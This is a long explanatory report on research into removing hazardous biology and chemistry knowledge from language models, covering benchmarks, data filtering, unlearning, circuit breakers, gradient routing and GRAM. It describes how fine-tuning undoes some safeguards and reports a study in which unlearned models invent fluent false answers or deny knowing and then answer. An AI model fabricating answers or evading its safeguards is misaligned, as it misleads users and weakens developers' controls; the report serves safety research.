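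The chemistry part of WMDP is also less precise than the biology part. It has only 408 questions, many of which cover general knowledge. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the margins of error are about 4 to 5 percentage points for chemistry and about 2 for biology. The four models in that report scored between 65% and 77% on chemistry, while Grok 4.6 scored 85.3%, so scores on this part are also approaching the maximum. EleutherAI repaired only the biology questions, and it is unclear how often models can guess the right chemistry answer from its length.

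A low score can also be misleading. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* used the chemistry questions to test SciGuard, a safeguard for chemistry models, and reported a large fall in accuracy. But the set-up included an instruction to pick an answer at random whenever a question might involve something hazardous. The fall shows that the safeguard changed the answers, but the underlying model may have known just as much chemistry.

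Li and colleagues thought their chemistry questions were useful for measuring hazardous knowledge, but they left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

None of these developers' reports describes a chemical equivalent of the VCT, with practical problems and a baseline from working chemists. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether models outperform experts in practical chemistry as they do on written virology tests, so the shortage of chemical tests is not evidence that chemical risk is low. A model's score on virology problems is a poor guide to how much it could help with a chemical weapon, because biology and chemistry require different materials and skills.

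## Experiments that remove the material before training

Suppose a developer has a corpus of 500 million documents, and 50,000 of them (1 in 10,000) are hazardous. A filter that catches 99% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would remove 49,500 hazardous documents and miss 500. It would also remove about 5 million harmless documents, so more than 99% of the documents it removed would be harmless.

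The numbers are invented, but any filter that looks for something rare has this problem. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter flags, here 99%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous, here about 1%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect filter:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This filter would have 99% precision and an F1 score of 0.99 on a test set in which half the documents were hazardous, but its F1 score on the full corpus is about 0.02. A high score on a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how much harmless text a filter will remove.

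One remedy is to run a second filter on whatever the first one flags. If the second were as accurate and made its errors independently, it would clear all but about 50,000 of the harmless documents, and precision would rise to about 50%. It would also wrongly clear 495 hazardous documents, roughly doubling the number missed. Real filters tend to misclassify the same documents, so the gain would probably be smaller.

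Researchers have to train models to find out how these filtering errors affect what a model learns. Losing 5 million harmless documents may not matter if other pages contain the same information, and the 500 harmful ones the filter missed may be enough to teach the model what the developer wanted to keep out.

### Comparing models trained with and without the material

In the basic experiment, researchers train two models from scratch, one on the full corpus and one on a filtered version, with the same design, settings and amount of text. They then give both models the same tests. Any difference in the scores should come from the filter, apart from some random variation between training runs. Comparing two commercial models can't isolate the filter's effect, because the models differ in many other ways.

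Filtering shrinks the corpus, so researchers have to make up the difference. Otherwise the filtered model will do worse simply because it was trained on less text. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) drew the filtered corpus in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* from a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered models were trained on the same number of examples. EleutherAI trained its filtered models on some of the remaining text twice.

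These experiments are expensive. Each of EleutherAI's full training runs took about five days on 128 high-end chips, and the computing contract for all of them cost $476,000. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such work as costly, error-prone and slow to give feedback. A mistake in the filter may be noticeable only after training has finished. Researchers outside the large companies therefore work with models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

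### Anthropic's experiment

Chen and colleagues aimed to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared half a dozen methods to find a classifier that was accurate but needed little enough compute to run on an entire corpus.

The method that required the least computation measured how densely a document used names from a prepared list. Another used a simple statistical classifier based on pairs of neighbouring words. A third compared two language models, one of which had been given harmful material, and flagged documents that this model predicted much better than the other. The remaining methods used a language model to apply a written description of harmful content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In one version, a small model was trained on labelled examples. In others, the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed instructions in its prompt.

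The team had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate some. The model wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary science questions, and a version without refusal training wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the benchmark of proxy knowledge. The prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

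Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model for the main filtering. Adding the list of names brought no consistent benefit. The team also tried adding the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step. The classifier scores suggested that this two-step filter would be the best of the three, but it slightly raised the models' WMDP scores instead of lowering them.

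Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones used to choose the classifier. They also think that harm may be hard to define in a prompt, and that a model can learn to recognize it better from examples. Whatever the explanation, the result is a reason not to judge a filter without training a model on the data that remains after filtering.

The small model on its own gave the headline result. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction. The calculation counts only the part of each score above the 25% expected from guessing:

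(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Both descriptions are correct, but a 33% cut sounds much larger than a fall of 2.9 percentage points. The margin of error on each score is 0.4 points, so the fall is probably real. It is small mainly because the unfiltered model had learned so few of the answers. If a model guesses at random whenever it hasn't learned the answer, these scores mean that the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of the answers and the model trained on filtered data about 8%. The experiment doesn't show whether the same filter would remove a third of what a much stronger model would otherwise learn.

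Filtering did little harm to other abilities. Scores on prose, computer code and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, did not drop significantly. Results in mathematics were too noisy to show a clear pattern. Performance in ordinary chemistry and biology suffered most when the team made the filter too aggressive. Developers can adjust how aggressive the filter is by changing the threshold, the score above which it removes a document. The 33% figure comes from one threshold picked out of several that the team tried, so it may slightly overstate how well the method works.

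### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute published a more detailed experiment the same month, August 2025. They focused on biology and trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Their two-stage filter combined a list of about 6,000 terms with a small classifier.

The word list is fast because it needs only a text search, and EleutherAI used it to screen more than 400 million documents. Running both stages on the whole corpus added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model. About half of that went to generating training examples for the classifier, a step a developer would have to do only once.

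In the team's own tests, the word list had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%. Filtering with the word list alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents. When the team added the classifier and removed only documents it rated more likely than not to contain proxy knowledge, the share fell to 0.94%, which suggests that much of the text the word list flagged was harmless.

The main results come from models trained with stricter filters. One filter used only the word list throughout training. The other, which the team considered its best, added the classifier in the final phase. The table gives scores on general tests and on the two repaired versions of the WMDP biology test, where random guessing would score 25%.

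| Filter | WMDP, repaired multiple choice | WMDP, choices hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list, with classifier in final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

Both filtered models scored about as well as chance when the choices were hidden. They still scored somewhat above chance on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because they could eliminate weak answers. By Anthropic's measure, the better filter removed about half of the above-chance score on the multiple-choice version and 84% of it when the choices were hidden. On the original, unrepaired questions, the reduction was 42%, fairly close to Anthropic's 33%.

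General scores hardly changed. The better filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is no reason to think that filtering improves a model. The team had not expected removing so much text to do so little damage. They concluded that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

That conclusion depends on what the tests cover. The team measured harmless biology with school and college questions, leaving out virology because it overlapped with WMDP. A vaccine researcher would want a model to know much of what the filter removed, so for that researcher the lower WMDP score is itself a loss, and none of the general tests in the table measures it.

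The filter also had an advantage that it would lack in practice. EleutherAI built the word list and trained the classifier using mostly scientific papers supplied with WMDP, including papers that the question writers had used. The filter was therefore well suited to removing the answers to this test, but it might be less thorough with hazardous knowledge that the test doesn't cover.

### How long the ignorance lasts

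The strongest result in *Deep Ignorance* is that the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The safeguards that EleutherAI added to finished models for comparison failed more than ten times sooner. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the safeguards used for comparison.

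EleutherAI acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to start such training could probably afford to continue it. The team hopes that assembling good text will be a greater obstacle, and cites the $200,000 cost of WMDP and its accompanying papers as a sign of how much expert work might be needed. But WMDP is a research product with carefully written questions, and the team says nobody knows how the text's quality affects the result.

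Resistance also matters more for open-weight models than the number of capable attackers might suggest. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that people can share a maliciously altered model, so one successful attempt could give many people access to it.

EleutherAI tried to strengthen the effect by teaching its models false biology. The team thought a model with wrong beliefs might be harder to correct than one with no beliefs, and an earlier Anthropic experiment had implanted false facts in a model. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the WMDP papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one that was close to nonsense. They mixed the results into the final phase of training.

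The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly on one kind of test, but they gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The team suspects the method failed partly because Claude had altered each paper separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn.

### Where filtering has worked less well

Filtering has worked less well against offensive text than against scientific knowledge. Two other groups removed toxic or otherwise harmful writing from their training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. EleutherAI tested one group's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to provoke.

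The team's explanation is that insulting someone requires no precise information and a model can pick up the general manner from almost anywhere, while a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) draws a similar distinction, though it calls the evidence "emerging". It also warns that developers can hardly be sure they have removed every harmful passage from a very large dataset.

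The record is mixed even for weapons-related knowledge. According to the *gpt oss* model card, OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models by reusing CBRN filters built for GPT-4o, with particular attention to hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate OpenAI report in which filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, and suggests that whether filtering works may depend on details of the method. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong. Casper and O'Brien also led the *Deep Ignorance* study, so they have some stake in the view that filtering can work when done well.

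In their review, filters that remove a whole field of science seem to give lasting protection, while filters aimed at a niche topic do not. A likely reason is that a model that keeps the surrounding science needs little extra text to learn the missing part. If so, a rare fact may be easy to keep out of a corpus but also easy to teach the model later. A developer who wants the model to stay ignorant of that fact would then have to remove a lot of ordinary science too, which legitimate users would object to.

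### Removing passages instead of whole documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested filters that remove only the relevant tokens from training data. By contrast, if a developer wanted a model to know no medicine, a filter that works on whole documents would have to either keep or delete an entire travel article about the Alps that included three sentences on treating altitude sickness.

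Language models can learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI trained on English documents, learned some basic French from scattered quotations. A document filter strict enough to catch every such passage would also remove a great deal of other text.

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

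The researchers labelled tokens using a tool that breaks down another model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. Tokens that strongly activated several medical features counted as medical, as did neighbouring tokens with weaker signals. The tool was too slow to run on the full corpus, so they used its labels to train a small classifier to do the filtering.

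They then tried two ways of keeping the flagged tokens out of training. In the first, the model could read these tokens as context but was not trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder hid the tokens completely. Hiding them was more effective. For the same loss of medical knowledge, both forms of token filtering did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

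The largest filtered models scored about as well as chance on two medical exams. They could still write sentences about medicine, but these were mostly wrong or repetitive, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Biology scores fell slightly, while scores in subjects further from medicine did not noticeably fall.

Token filtering also made refusal training more effective. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more non-medical questions. The model trained on filtered documents learned the distinction poorly and refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones. These results partly address a common worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to avoid it.

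### What happens as models grow

Rathi and Radford's most surprising finding is that filtering became more effective in larger models. They measured this by asking how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. If a filtered model trained with computing power *C* does only as well as an unfiltered model trained with *C*′, the slowdown is:

slowdown = *C* / *C*′

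For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with hidden tokens. The model trained with hidden tokens had used thousands of times more computing than an unfiltered model would have needed to learn the same amount of medicine. The exact figure is less certain than the trend. In training runs of this kind, computing grows roughly with the square of the model's size, so the smallest model in the study would have used about 1/870 as much as the largest. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore appears to depend on extending the trend below the smallest model.

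The slowdown is also a relative measure. Larger filtered models still got better at medicine, but more slowly than unfiltered ones, so the gap widened. A developer worried about weapons would want to know whether a filtered model eventually learns enough to help an attacker, and a widening gap doesn't rule that out.

Medical text is easier to filter precisely than weapons text because it is more common. If 5% of the documents in the opening example were medical, the same filter would have a precision of about 84%, compared with 1% for the hazardous documents. When Rathi and Radford added mistakes to their classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could partly compensate by removing far more text and training larger models, but this also reduced overall performance.

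Estimates of durability also vary. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, document filtering withstood only about 1.5 times as much further training as a leading unlearning method, while hiding tokens withstood 13 times as much. EleutherAI had found a much larger advantage for document filtering. The two teams compared document filtering with different safeguards, and they also used different tests. Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicted medical papers, whereas EleutherAI used exam questions. A model may get better at predicting papers once it learns their style and vocabulary, before it learns many facts.

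*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) built on this work by adding active suppression to document filtering. At intervals during pretraining, the method showed the model some of the removed medical documents and adjusted its weights to make it worse at predicting them. For the largest model, with about 1 billion weights, bringing predictions of medical papers up to the level of an unfiltered model took 20 times as much further training as with filtering alone. For the smallest model, it took only three times as much. Suppression also did some damage to the models' performance in biology, though less than in medicine.

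Both studies found that their methods worked better as models grew, but even their largest models are far smaller than commercial ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that remain. The 500 missed documents in the opening example would then matter more than the 49,500 removed. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) begins to study the question in protein models.

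Developers could spread the cost of filtering by sharing filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes this for material such as bioweapon protocols, because filters are easy to share and no developer gains from having such text in its corpus. That argument is convincing for the most hazardous documents, but developers would find it harder to agree on a filter that also removed much of the text on virology.

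### Text that a user or search tool supplies

Filtering controls only what a model learns in training. A user can still paste a scientific paper into the prompt, and many models can search the web, so a filtered model may be able to use information that its developer removed from the training data.

EleutherAI tested whether filtered models could use information supplied in the prompt, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance from memory, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This ability to use supplied text is the main limit of data filtering. A better filter would not remove it, because models learn it from the whole corpus. EleutherAI found that circuit breaking could interfere with the use of supplied text, which is one reason it recommends combining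 methods.

The team replies to this problem that a person with the same search tool could run the search without the model. If the model only finds and repeats a passage, it provides little uplift. The experiment fits that description quite well, because the team had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand.

The reply is weaker for harder tasks, because a person can run the same search and still not understand the results. Anthropic worries about one such task, sorting through contradictory sources. EleutherAI gave its models exactly the right passage each time, with nothing misleading around it, so the experiment can't show how well a filtered model would handle many difficult papers. The lack of background knowledge might seriously handicap the model, or the model might learn what it needed from the papers themselves.

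One consolation, according to Rathi and Radford, is that a model that has to work out an unfamiliar subject from supplied text will probably write down more of its reasoning, which gives a monitoring program more to check.

The ability to use supplied text can even be an advantage in a closed-weight model. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could train a filtered model and connect it to a library of dual-use research only when a trusted user, such as a vetted virologist, needs it. Rathi and Radford propose further training a separate version of the filtered model on the missing material for such users, which they expect to be much cheaper than training a second model from scratch. Developers of open-weight models can't rely on either arrangement to keep the material from other users.

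## Experiments that remove or isolate knowledge inside a model

Data filtering has to happen before training, and it produces a model with a fixed set of gaps. A developer who discovers a problem afterwards would have to repeat the whole training run to filter again. The gaps also affect everyone who uses the model, including virologists who design vaccines. Anthropic points out that a company wanting one version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another for everyone else would have to train two models, at a prohibitive cost.

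Researchers have looked for cheaper ways to get the same result. Unlearning modifies a finished model to remove the chosen knowledge. A newer approach controls where in the model that knowledge accumulates during training, so the developer can later delete it or keep it for trusted users.

### Unlearning

Computer scientists first studied unlearning for privacy reasons, since data-protection law can require a company to delete what it holds about a person. Weapons knowledge is harder to remove because the developer wants to erase a whole subject but has only a sample of the texts that teach it.

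In 2024, Li and colleagues published a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model alongside the WMDP benchmark. One version of their paper calls the method Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. Later papers call it representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) and describe it slightly differently.

RMU works on activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer passes its activations to the next. RMU fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces abnormal activations at one layer, which leaves the later layers with little usable information. It also keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values.

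If *A*(*x*) stands for the original model's activations on a text *x*, and *A*′(*x*) for those of the model being changed, the training program tries to minimise:

forget penalty = ‖*A*′(*x*) − (*A*(*x*) + *c* **v**)‖², for hazardous text

retain penalty = ‖*A*′(*x*) − *A*(*x*)‖², for harmless text

total = forget penalty + *α* × retain penalty

The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. The vector **v** is the direction in which the method pushes the activations, *c* sets how far it pushes them, and *α* sets the weight given to preserving everything else. Li and colleagues chose **v** by comparing the model's activations when it was told it was a novice in a subject with its activations when it was told it was an expert. The later version uses a random direction, which suggests that disturbing the activations matters more than making them resemble a novice's.

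RMU takes little compute because it changes the weights in only a few layers. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took an average of about four minutes on two graphics cards.

Li and colleagues tested the method on models with 7 billion and 34 billion weights. On the biology part of WMDP, the smaller model's score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and the larger one's from 76.3% to 30.9%, where guessing would score 25%. Their scores on MMLU, the general exam, fell by 1.5 and 3.9 percentage points. Three older methods left the smaller model scoring at least 45% on WMDP biology and did more damage to its general knowledge.

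A score of 29% may be too low to result from lost knowledge alone. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so a model that had lost the knowledge but could still compare the answers might score higher than 29%. RMU probably also interferes with the model's ability to process the questions.

The method also removed harmless knowledge. The model retained its knowledge of college biology, but its scores on MMLU's introductory virology questions dropped sharply. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology papers as the text to preserve, but they got better results with Wikipedia articles, whose content differed more from the hazardous text. The method therefore had few examples of the biology it should keep.

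Li and colleagues' own checks suggested that the hazardous knowledge was gone. Researchers later found that unlearning had often suppressed such knowledge without erasing it. In 2024, the team had already proposed the method mainly for closed-weight models and acknowledged that people could still reteach the material to an open-weight model. They suggested that a company could serve the unlearned model to ordinary users and the original to approved ones, such as virology researchers.

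### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, developed a related technique. Circuit breaking is aimed at harmful output in general, whereas Li and colleagues wanted to remove particular subjects. It also disturbs activations, but it doesn't need an arbitrary direction or distance. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to the original ones:

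rerouting penalty = max(0, cos *θ*)

Here *θ* is the angle between the old and new activations. The penalty is 1 when they point the same way and falls to 0 at a right angle. It stays at 0 beyond that, so it does not push them further apart. A second penalty preserves the activations on harmless text, as in RMU. Training starts with all the weight on the disruption penalty and gradually shifts weight to the second until the two are equal.

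If the technique works, a model that begins to write a harmful answer produces nonsense or stops partway through. The developer needs examples of the harmful output but does not have to anticipate every request that might lead to it. The technique left general ability largely unaffected in the two models that Zou and colleagues tested. Conversation scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for one model and from 8.05 to 8.00 for the other.

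### Whether unlearned models admit what they no longer know

Gu and colleagues investigated whether models respond that they don't know something after unlearning. They used nine unlearning methods, two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, and biology questions from WMDP. They defined a model as dishonest if it invents an answer in place of forgotten knowledge, or if it responds that it doesn't know and then answers when asked again. This definition covers only the model's outputs and does not require intent to deceive.

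None of the nine methods met the team's standards. RMU did best overall at removing knowledge while preserving other abilities, but the resulting model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty on only 1.4% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for the original model, which knew many of the answers. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from sale because of its risks to the heart, the RMU model made up a description of it.

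Another method trained the model to reply "I don't know". The model often did, but its WMDP score stayed high, so most of the knowledge was still there.

A third group of methods lowers the probability of the correct answers. The resulting models favoured the last option in multiple-choice questions, whatever it said. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the models chose it often, and they chose it about as often when the researchers replaced it with "I like the weather in California". When the researchers shuffled the options, the rate dropped to about 20%, as expected from random choice among five.

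Gu and colleagues also propose a partial remedy called ReVa. They take a model treated with RMU, find the activation pattern that accompanies its occasional refusals, and train the model to produce that pattern on the forgotten subject. The model then declined to answer 61% of the questions, and declined 45% both when first asked and after a follow-up. For an RMU model simply trained to reply "I don't know", the corresponding figures were 63% and 26%. ReVa did little for multiple-choice questions, where the model chose "I don't know" only 7% of the time. All of these tests used one benchmark and fairly small models.

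A model that has undergone unlearning may invent an answer in place of the removed one. This may hinder someone who wants to build a weapon, but it also misleads a medical student, who can't tell from the fluent, false answer that a developer removed the real one. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which proposes an alternative to unlearning, warns that an unlearned model's wrong answers may still contain usable hazardous information.

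### Gradient routing

Ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject across many weights, which makes it hard to find afterwards. With gradient routing, developers choose in advance which weights will store it. After each prediction, the training program calculates a gradient, which indicates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. For selected text, gradient routing blocks part of the gradient so that the text changes only the chosen weights.

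Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the idea in *Gradient Routing* by sending what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single position in its activations. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position, though the team had not routed them.

In another experiment, the team trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mentioned trees or forests. They added extra neurons, which are small computing units, directed what the model learned from those stories into these neurons, and deleted them after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed more knowledge than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data, but it did more damage to the model's other abilities.

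Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. Neurons that have specialised in forests also help to predict the unlabelled forest stories. That leaves less error for the rest of the model to correct, so it learns less about forests. Filtering has no such effect, and the whole model learns from any forest stories the filter misses.

The team also tried to isolate virology in a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the chosen neurons initially made the model much worse at predicting all kinds of text. After further training to repair the damage and a little training on virology, its prediction error was still 0.18 higher than before on virology papers, but only 0.03 higher on general text.

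Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and measured how much knowledge leaks from unlabelled text into the rest of the model. They trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, the model after the removal was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. The leak was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

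The researchers then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. After the removal, it was worse at predicting biology articles than a model trained without them. It was also worse at this than a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment, but it kept more knowledge of the other three subjects than that model did. The method needed about 5% or 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

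### GRAM

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this work to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), comes from a collaboration between Anthropic and AE Studio, a software and research company. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer for each category of dual-use knowledge. The main experiment had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp is an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code.
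2. When the model trains on general text, its general weights learn as usual. The program occasionally switches on a random module too, so that the model learns to handle general text whether or not the modules are present.
3. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions. The module always learns from the result. In the simplest description, the general weights stay frozen, but in the main experiment the program froze them only about half the time.
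4. After training, the developer can delete the virology module or leave it in place.

The general weights supply grammar and common knowledge, so a module only has to learn what is specific to its subject. An older design without these shared weights did badly on small categories because each module had to learn basic language separately.

The output of the modified part of a layer is a sum:

output = general + *m*₁ × virology + *m*₂ × cybersecurity + *m*₃ × nuclear physics + *m*₄ × Lisp

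Each *m* is 1 if the developer keeps the module and 0 if not. Four independent choices give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model from one training run, while filtering would need 16 runs.

### GRAM's results

Roland and colleagues measured how well each version predicted text, using a compute ratio that compares it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on everything. A ratio of 0.6 means the version predicts a given kind of text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training.

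They began with children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The topic of aliens had a ratio of 0.99 with its module on. A topic whose module was off had a ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on it. The last two ratios are not close to zero because stories on every topic share the same simple language.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each category. GRAM closely matched data filtering in what it removed and what it kept, and the removal was about as durable. The paper reports results for six of the 16 module combinations the design allows: all four modules off, each module on alone, and all four on. Virology performance was as good with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, although the model had never trained with more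 than one module active.

A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the main test. The developer trains a model on filtered text, then trains a small set of add-on weights, known as LoRA, for each removed subject. GRAM did better in two other tests. Switching on several modules together made the LoRA version worse at everything. When the team removed the labels from half the training text, the average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA.

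That result is encouraging, because no classifier finds every relevant document. But the team removed labels at random, while a real classifier's mistakes follow patterns. For example, it might consistently miss virology in news articles. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a subject for further research.

The team also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and larger GRAM models fell further behind ordinary models on the removed subjects. As with Rathi and Radford's results, this is a relative measure, and larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. The team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's score on the subject it kept was oddly high, which they attribute to a poorly chosen setting.

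The paper's results across model sizes come from versions that kept virology and lost the other three subjects, so they are only indirect evidence about removing biology from larger models. None of the experiments had a module for chemistry.

Text prediction is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. It usually improves along with performance on practical tasks, but the experiments did not test whether a model without its virology module could still help someone solve a laboratory problem. The team did not fine-tune any of these models into an assistant, and they do not know whether doing so would weaken the separation. When Anthropic announced the work in July 2026, it had not used GRAM in any production model and was not sure it ever would.

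Readers of Roland and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong raised the more basic objection that a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing knowledge itself or learn it from documents that a user supplies. One reply was that the developer of a closed-weight model could monitor those documents, and that the user would at least need more computing to make the model work from them.

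Such monitoring is impossible with open-weight models, but GRAM could still be useful because a developer could delete the dual-use modules before releasing the weights. According to AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei has cited the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

### The entanglement problem

All of these methods require separating the knowledge to remove from the knowledge to keep. *Mark, Don't Erase* observes that hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that they share ways of reasoning and depend on the same weights. Changing those weights to suppress hazardous knowledge can therefore make a model worse at ordinary science.

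Better methods can reduce some of this damage. Deleting a GRAM module leaves the general weights untouched, whereas RMU changes weights that the model also uses for other subjects. But no method can separate knowledge that serves both harmful and legitimate purposes, such as how a virus enters a cell. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others that depend on it, and claim only that gradient routing could reduce that harm.

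In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, filtering out only the biology articles also made a model worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though it had trained on all of those. The GRAM experiments are less informative about this kind of spillover. Their measure of general performance covers educational web pages, computer code and papers from many fields, so a loss confined to immunology or cell biology would hardly affect it.

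The breadth of the category also matters, as it does for a filter. Excluding only text about biological weapons may leave a model able to infer much of the missing information from general biology, but excluding all biology makes it useless to biologists. A virology module is intermediate in breadth, and the developer has to decide which doctors, students and researchers should have access to it.

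*Mark, Don't Erase* proposes marking hazardous knowledge during training instead of removing it, so that the model learns to refuse questions about it while still answering harmless ones. This could preserve the model's knowledge of neighbouring biology, but the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, so the approach loses the main advantage of filtering and GRAM for open-weight models.

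## Biological sequence models trained without viral data

Hazardous material is easier to separate from harmless material when the training data carry labels. Ordinary text rarely has reliable labels. Biological sequence models learn instead from databases of genes and proteins, which usually record the organism each entry came from. The developers of two well-known models, ESM3-open and Evo 2, used these labels to leave out large sets of viral data.

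Biological sequence models are specialist tools that help researchers predict what a mutation does or design a new protein. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that the worry about their training data does not extend to off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. But the two kinds of model are starting to work together. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, expects language models that act as agents to make the specialist tools much easier for non-experts to use.

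### How a protein model resembles a text model

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, and biologists write each as a letter, so a protein becomes a string of letters, often several hundred long. *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale's announcement of its protein model, describes training that hides parts of each protein and has the model predict them from the rest, like filling the gap in "k_tchen". Evo 2 works on DNA, which has an alphabet of four letters. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* says that Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter, much as a text model predicts the next word.

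The patterns in this data come from evolution. If a protein needs a particular letter at some position, organisms with a different letter there tend to die out, and few of their sequences reach the databases. A trained model can therefore estimate whether a mutation is harmful from the probabilities it gives to two letters:

mutation score = ln *p*(new letter) − ln *p*(original letter)

A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation damages the protein. Researchers check the scores by ranking many mutations from worst to best and comparing the order with laboratory measurements. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between a mutation's positions in the two lists, and there are *n* mutations and no ties, the agreement is:

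*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

This is the Spearman correlation. It is 1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. A model that ranked four mutations correctly except for swapping the last two would score 0.8.

Sequence data are also easier to filter than prose. Filtering text requires judging what a page means, but a sequence entry describes one thing, and a developer who wants to remove viruses can start by checking each entry's label.

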